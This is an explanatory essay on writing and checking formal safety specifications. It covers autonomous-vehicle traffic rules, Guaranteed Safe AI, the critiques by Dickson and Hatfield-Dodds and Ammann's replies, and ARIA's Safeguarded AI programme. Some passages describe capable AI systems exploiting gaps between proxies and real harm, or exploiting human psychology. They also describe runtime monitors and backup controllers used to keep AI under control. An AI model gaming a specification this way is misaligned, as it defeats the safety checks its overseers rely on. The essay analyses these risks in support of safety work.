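Suppose another page of the traffic rules tells drivers to obey a police officer's signals even when these conflict with other rules. An officer waves a vehicle through while somebody is waiting at the edge of the crossing, and the detector counts that person as a pedestrian on the crossing. The crossing formula therefore forbids the vehicle to move. The formula matches the sentence it was written from, but it is too strong once the exception applies. A judge given only that sentence and the formula cannot detect the problem. The same exception may also require changes to dozens of other formulas.

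Terms that appear in more than one rule cause similar trouble. In the crossing rule, "stopped" means the vehicle is at rest. In a rule about letting passengers out, it might mean at rest with the parking brake on. If a translator uses the symbol s for both, at least one of the formulas will be wrong, although each looks right when compared with the sentence it translates.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the specification includes this rule, where t means that a tram is approaching and k that the vehicle is on the tram track:

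```
always (t → eventually within 5 s (not k))
```

A pedestrian steps out as the vehicle is passing over a track, and the vehicle stops with its back wheels on the rails. A tram then approaches while the pedestrian is still crossing. The vehicle cannot obey both the crossing rule, which requires it to stay, and the tram rule, which requires it to move.

Engineers need to check whether the vehicle can obey both rules whatever the pedestrians and trams do. Researchers call this property realizability, and it is much harder to compute than whether any trace satisfies both rules. A solver will always find such a trace here, because an empty street satisfies both. Two hundred rules also make 19,900 pairs to check, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

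A conflict between two duties tends to be noticed, because nobody can build a vehicle that provably obeys both. A conflict between two assumptions about the environment is more dangerous. If one assumption is that trams always stop for vehicles and another implies that they sometimes do not, every rule follows from the contradiction, so the proof succeeds but provides no evidence that the vehicle obeys the rules.

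The rules will also change over time. One open problem Lahiri lists is how to formalize a requested change so that it fits with the existing specifications. An engineer who adds an exception for ambulances needs to check the other rules again, even if nobody has edited them.

### Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for

Suppose the vehicle stops for a pedestrian, a passenger opens a door, and a cyclist hits the door. None of the 200 rules covers doors. Even if every translation is faithful and the proof is correct, the specification as a whole is too weak.

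To find a missing rule, someone has to start from possible harms, by studying accident reports, searching a simulator for injuries, or asking people who know the equipment how it could hurt someone. Comparing the text with the formulas will not reveal the rule, and neither will translating the text again, because the missing rule was never written down. Asking someone about two candidate formulas will not reveal a missing rule about doors if neither formula mentions doors.

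Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed by making separate lists and comparing them. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so both teams missed about 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. But if both teams started from the same traffic law, they will tend to find the same hazards and overlook the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

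Another remedy is to write fewer, broader rules. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant, a property that a software module must always preserve, can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. If five broad properties replace the 200 rules, each needs only a 98% chance of being faithful for a 90% chance that all five are. A rule that no part of the vehicle may strike a person or be struck by one would cover the cyclist and the door, even if its writers had not considered doors.

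Broad rules are hard to check because they use broad terms. To prove that nobody will ever collide with the vehicle, an engineer needs a model of how passengers and cyclists behave, and sensors that detect them. A rule that requires the doors to stay locked while the vehicle is in a traffic lane is much easier to check, but it protects people only from the hazard its author had in mind.

### When several checks help

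Passing several checks is better evidence than passing one, but how much better depends on whether the checks miss the same faults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that if two safety components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases.

The next table applies this to the translator that is right 70% of the time. Each check passes 90% of faithful translations and 20% of unfaithful ones, and the checks wrongly reject faithful translations independently of one another. In the last column, every check passes the same one in 20 unfaithful translations, for example because the checks all share a misreading, but each check still passes 20% of unfaithful translations in total.

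| Checks passed | Faithful translations that survive | Accepted rules that are faithful, if misses are independent | The same, if every check misses 5% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 81% | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.98% | 96.5% |

If the checks miss faults independently, five are enough to meet the 99.95% target, though they reject 41% of the faithful translations. If the checks share the blind spot, the proportion of accepted rules that are faithful never gets much above 97%. It falls slightly after the third check, because further checks keep rejecting faithful translations while the faults in the blind spot always pass. At 96.9%, a set of 200 rules would contain about six faulty ones.

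A few studies roughly show how much real checks overlap. On university mathematics, Gemini accepted almost every statement that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the second judge added little. Monty, the tool for Java requirements, combines checks that are less alike. The full system, with its program tests and simulated user, did 5 to 12 percentage points better than comparing clauses alone, depending on the model. A real user would probably help less, because the simulated one had access to the correct formula.

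Automated tests and AI auditors have also found faults in specifications that people had already reviewed. These results show that a second check caught something the first had missed, but not how many faults both would miss. To measure that, researchers would have to run every check on the same set of known faults and record which ones they all miss. The set would need to include altered symbols as well as misreadings and missing rules, which different checks are most likely to miss together.

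### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues propose relying on formal specifications for far more than vehicles. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

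The specification has to express society's limits on risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally set by collective deliberation. They rank ways of writing specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. At level 3, people write limited properties by hand that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 5, an AI system writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them, which is roughly what a project with 200 AI-translated rules would attempt. Level 6 requires people to write comprehensive safety properties by hand, and level 7 covers everything people might want in any context. Because the scale assumes success, it does not help anyone judge whether a particular specification is right.

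For vehicles, they suggest a "rulebook", an idea from earlier research in which some rules take priority over others. If the tram rule ranked above the crossing rule, the vehicle would have to leave the track even with somebody on the crossing. This would resolve the conflict, but the vehicle might hit the pedestrian. The ranking is part of the specification, so someone has to check that it matches what people want. Here the specification's author might prefer to add a rule that vehicles must not enter the track unless there is room to stop beyond it.

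Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety specifications are difficult to write. A specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a definition of harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world. Engineers can use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. But an AI system that searches hard for ways to achieve its goal may find cases in which the proxy doesn't match the actual harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

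It also makes the arithmetic about 200 rules look optimistic. A fault that would almost never matter in ordinary driving could matter a great deal if a capable system finds that exploiting it shortens trips. A specification with one weak rule may then be little better than one with 17 weak rules.

They offer two main reasons for hope. First, the safety of a whole system can be easier to specify than the safety of its components. For example, an engineer can define a collision between a vehicle and a person, but nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian. Second, AI systems can suggest specifications, criticize them and find cases on which two candidates differ. Roy and Huang's program already finds such cases for short temporal formulas, but nobody has shown that it scales to a specification of harm.

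### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson published a critique of these proposals in 2024, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann quotes Dickson as arguing that AI progress will help with proofs, but that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modeling and specification. For example, guaranteeing that a chatbot will never misinform anyone requires a definition of misinformation, which is hard to give because even a genuine photograph misleads people if it is labeled with the wrong date. Dickson adds that if only a superintelligent AI could solve such problems, the solution would come too late.

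Events since then support part of this argument. AI systems now prove major theorems in days, and the statement has become the part that most needs human attention. But AI systems have also become much better at translating and auditing statements, long before anything like the superintelligence Dickson had in mind. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where experts have already agreed on the definitions. AI systems have had no comparable success with terms like "misinformation" or "harm".

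Ammann concedes the chatbot example, because ordinary language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. For other uses, Ammann mainly replies that specifications can be less demanding than Dickson supposes. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must never enter, such as an unsafe temperature in a chemical plant, without formalizing human preferences, and they can treat the system's performance separately.

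A safety specification may not need to define safety fully. In one design that Ammann describes, a capable AI controls the system as long as a simple backup controller could still bring it back to safety. A monitor looks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup before it would be too late for the backup to do so. For a vehicle approaching a crossing, the backup might brake at 5 m/s². At 45 km/h, the vehicle needs about 22 m to stop, including half a second to react. The AI can drive in any way while at least that much distance remains before the crossing, and nobody has to specify what good driving is. Somebody still has to specify where the vehicle can safely end up, because some stopping places, such as a tram track, are not safe.

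Ammann also favors rules that are deliberately too strong. To keep a lab from making dangerous viruses, Ammann would forbid any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell. The alternative is to predict how each virus would affect the human body, which Dickson considers hopeless for now. Ammann's rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but forbidding too much usually leads to lost money or inconvenience rather than deaths. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, goes further and suggests that DNA synthesizers make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. "The sequence is on the list" is a very easy rule to translate. The board still has to make the difficult judgment about which sequences are safe, but it can do so one sequence at a time, without a general definition of harm.

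This is the best answer to Dickson because it avoids the terms that are hardest to define. It works less well when a system faces several dangers at once. The A320 that landed at Warsaw had a lock that enforced a cautious rule against reverse thrust in flight, and the lock delayed braking on the ground. An engineer therefore cannot assume that making each of 200 rules stricter makes the whole set safer.

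Dickson also objects to promises of zero failures. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK's research programme in this area, replied that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That makes the promise more realistic, but people must still define the harm before they can estimate its probability.

Ammann also argues that a formal specification is at least explicit, so many people can inspect it. This is an advantage over training a model on written principles, where nobody can be sure how the principles will affect its behavior. The experiments on expert review showed that inspection has limits, but people can't inspect a rule at all if it exists only in a model's weights.

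Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk is the other main critique Ammann answers, was not persuaded. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. A second commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, one of the dangers Ammann hopes to contain.

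Ammann's post partly answers this by suggesting that the AI need not talk to people at all. It could be limited to solving formal problems, with a proof that each solution is correct and unique, so that its only choice about what to reveal is whether to answer. This would work for tasks that people can state formally and that have a single solution, which excludes most of what people now ask of AI systems. But Ammann claims only that narrow uses, such as secure software and electricity grids, would still reduce the risk substantially.

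### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could run physical systems, such as energy networks, while a "gatekeeper" checked every action against a formal specification.

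ARIA has changed the plan a good deal. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI advanced faster than expected and the agency dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems. Existing projects of that kind, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with eight funded projects. ARIA also cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on specialized machine learning and moved the money into tools for modeling and proof.

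The change moves the work to a domain where specifications are easier to write. ARIA does not give the difficulty of writing them as its reason, so the change is not a concession to Dickson. A computer can evaluate exactly whether a program has followed a rule about which messages it may send, but a rule about pedestrians depends on a detector. So even if the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will be weak evidence about rules for streets or power stations.

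The programme's current plan treats specifications as a central problem. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding work on tools that help people state what they want, including when several people each know only part of it. Other tools will look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Separate projects address whose preferences a specification should express when people disagree about acceptable risks. That question goes beyond the usual one of whether a formula matches its author's intent, because a safety rule may affect millions of people who had no part in writing it.

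ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the people who wrote it may have overlooked ways to attack the system. The call therefore combines proof with red-teaming. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent red team, which can watch their work throughout, then has a week to try to break into it. The last week of each cycle is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

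The red team starts from the damage an attacker could do and looks for any way to cause it, instead of comparing a formula with a sentence. It can therefore discover an attack that no rule forbids. If it finds nothing in a week, the specification may still have gaps, especially if the red team and the specification's writers make the same assumptions about how attackers behave. The call also leaves out attacks that trick people, misuse a badly configured system or tamper with hardware. Even if a program met its specification and survived every red-team exercise, an employee could still give the password to a convincing impostor on the phone.
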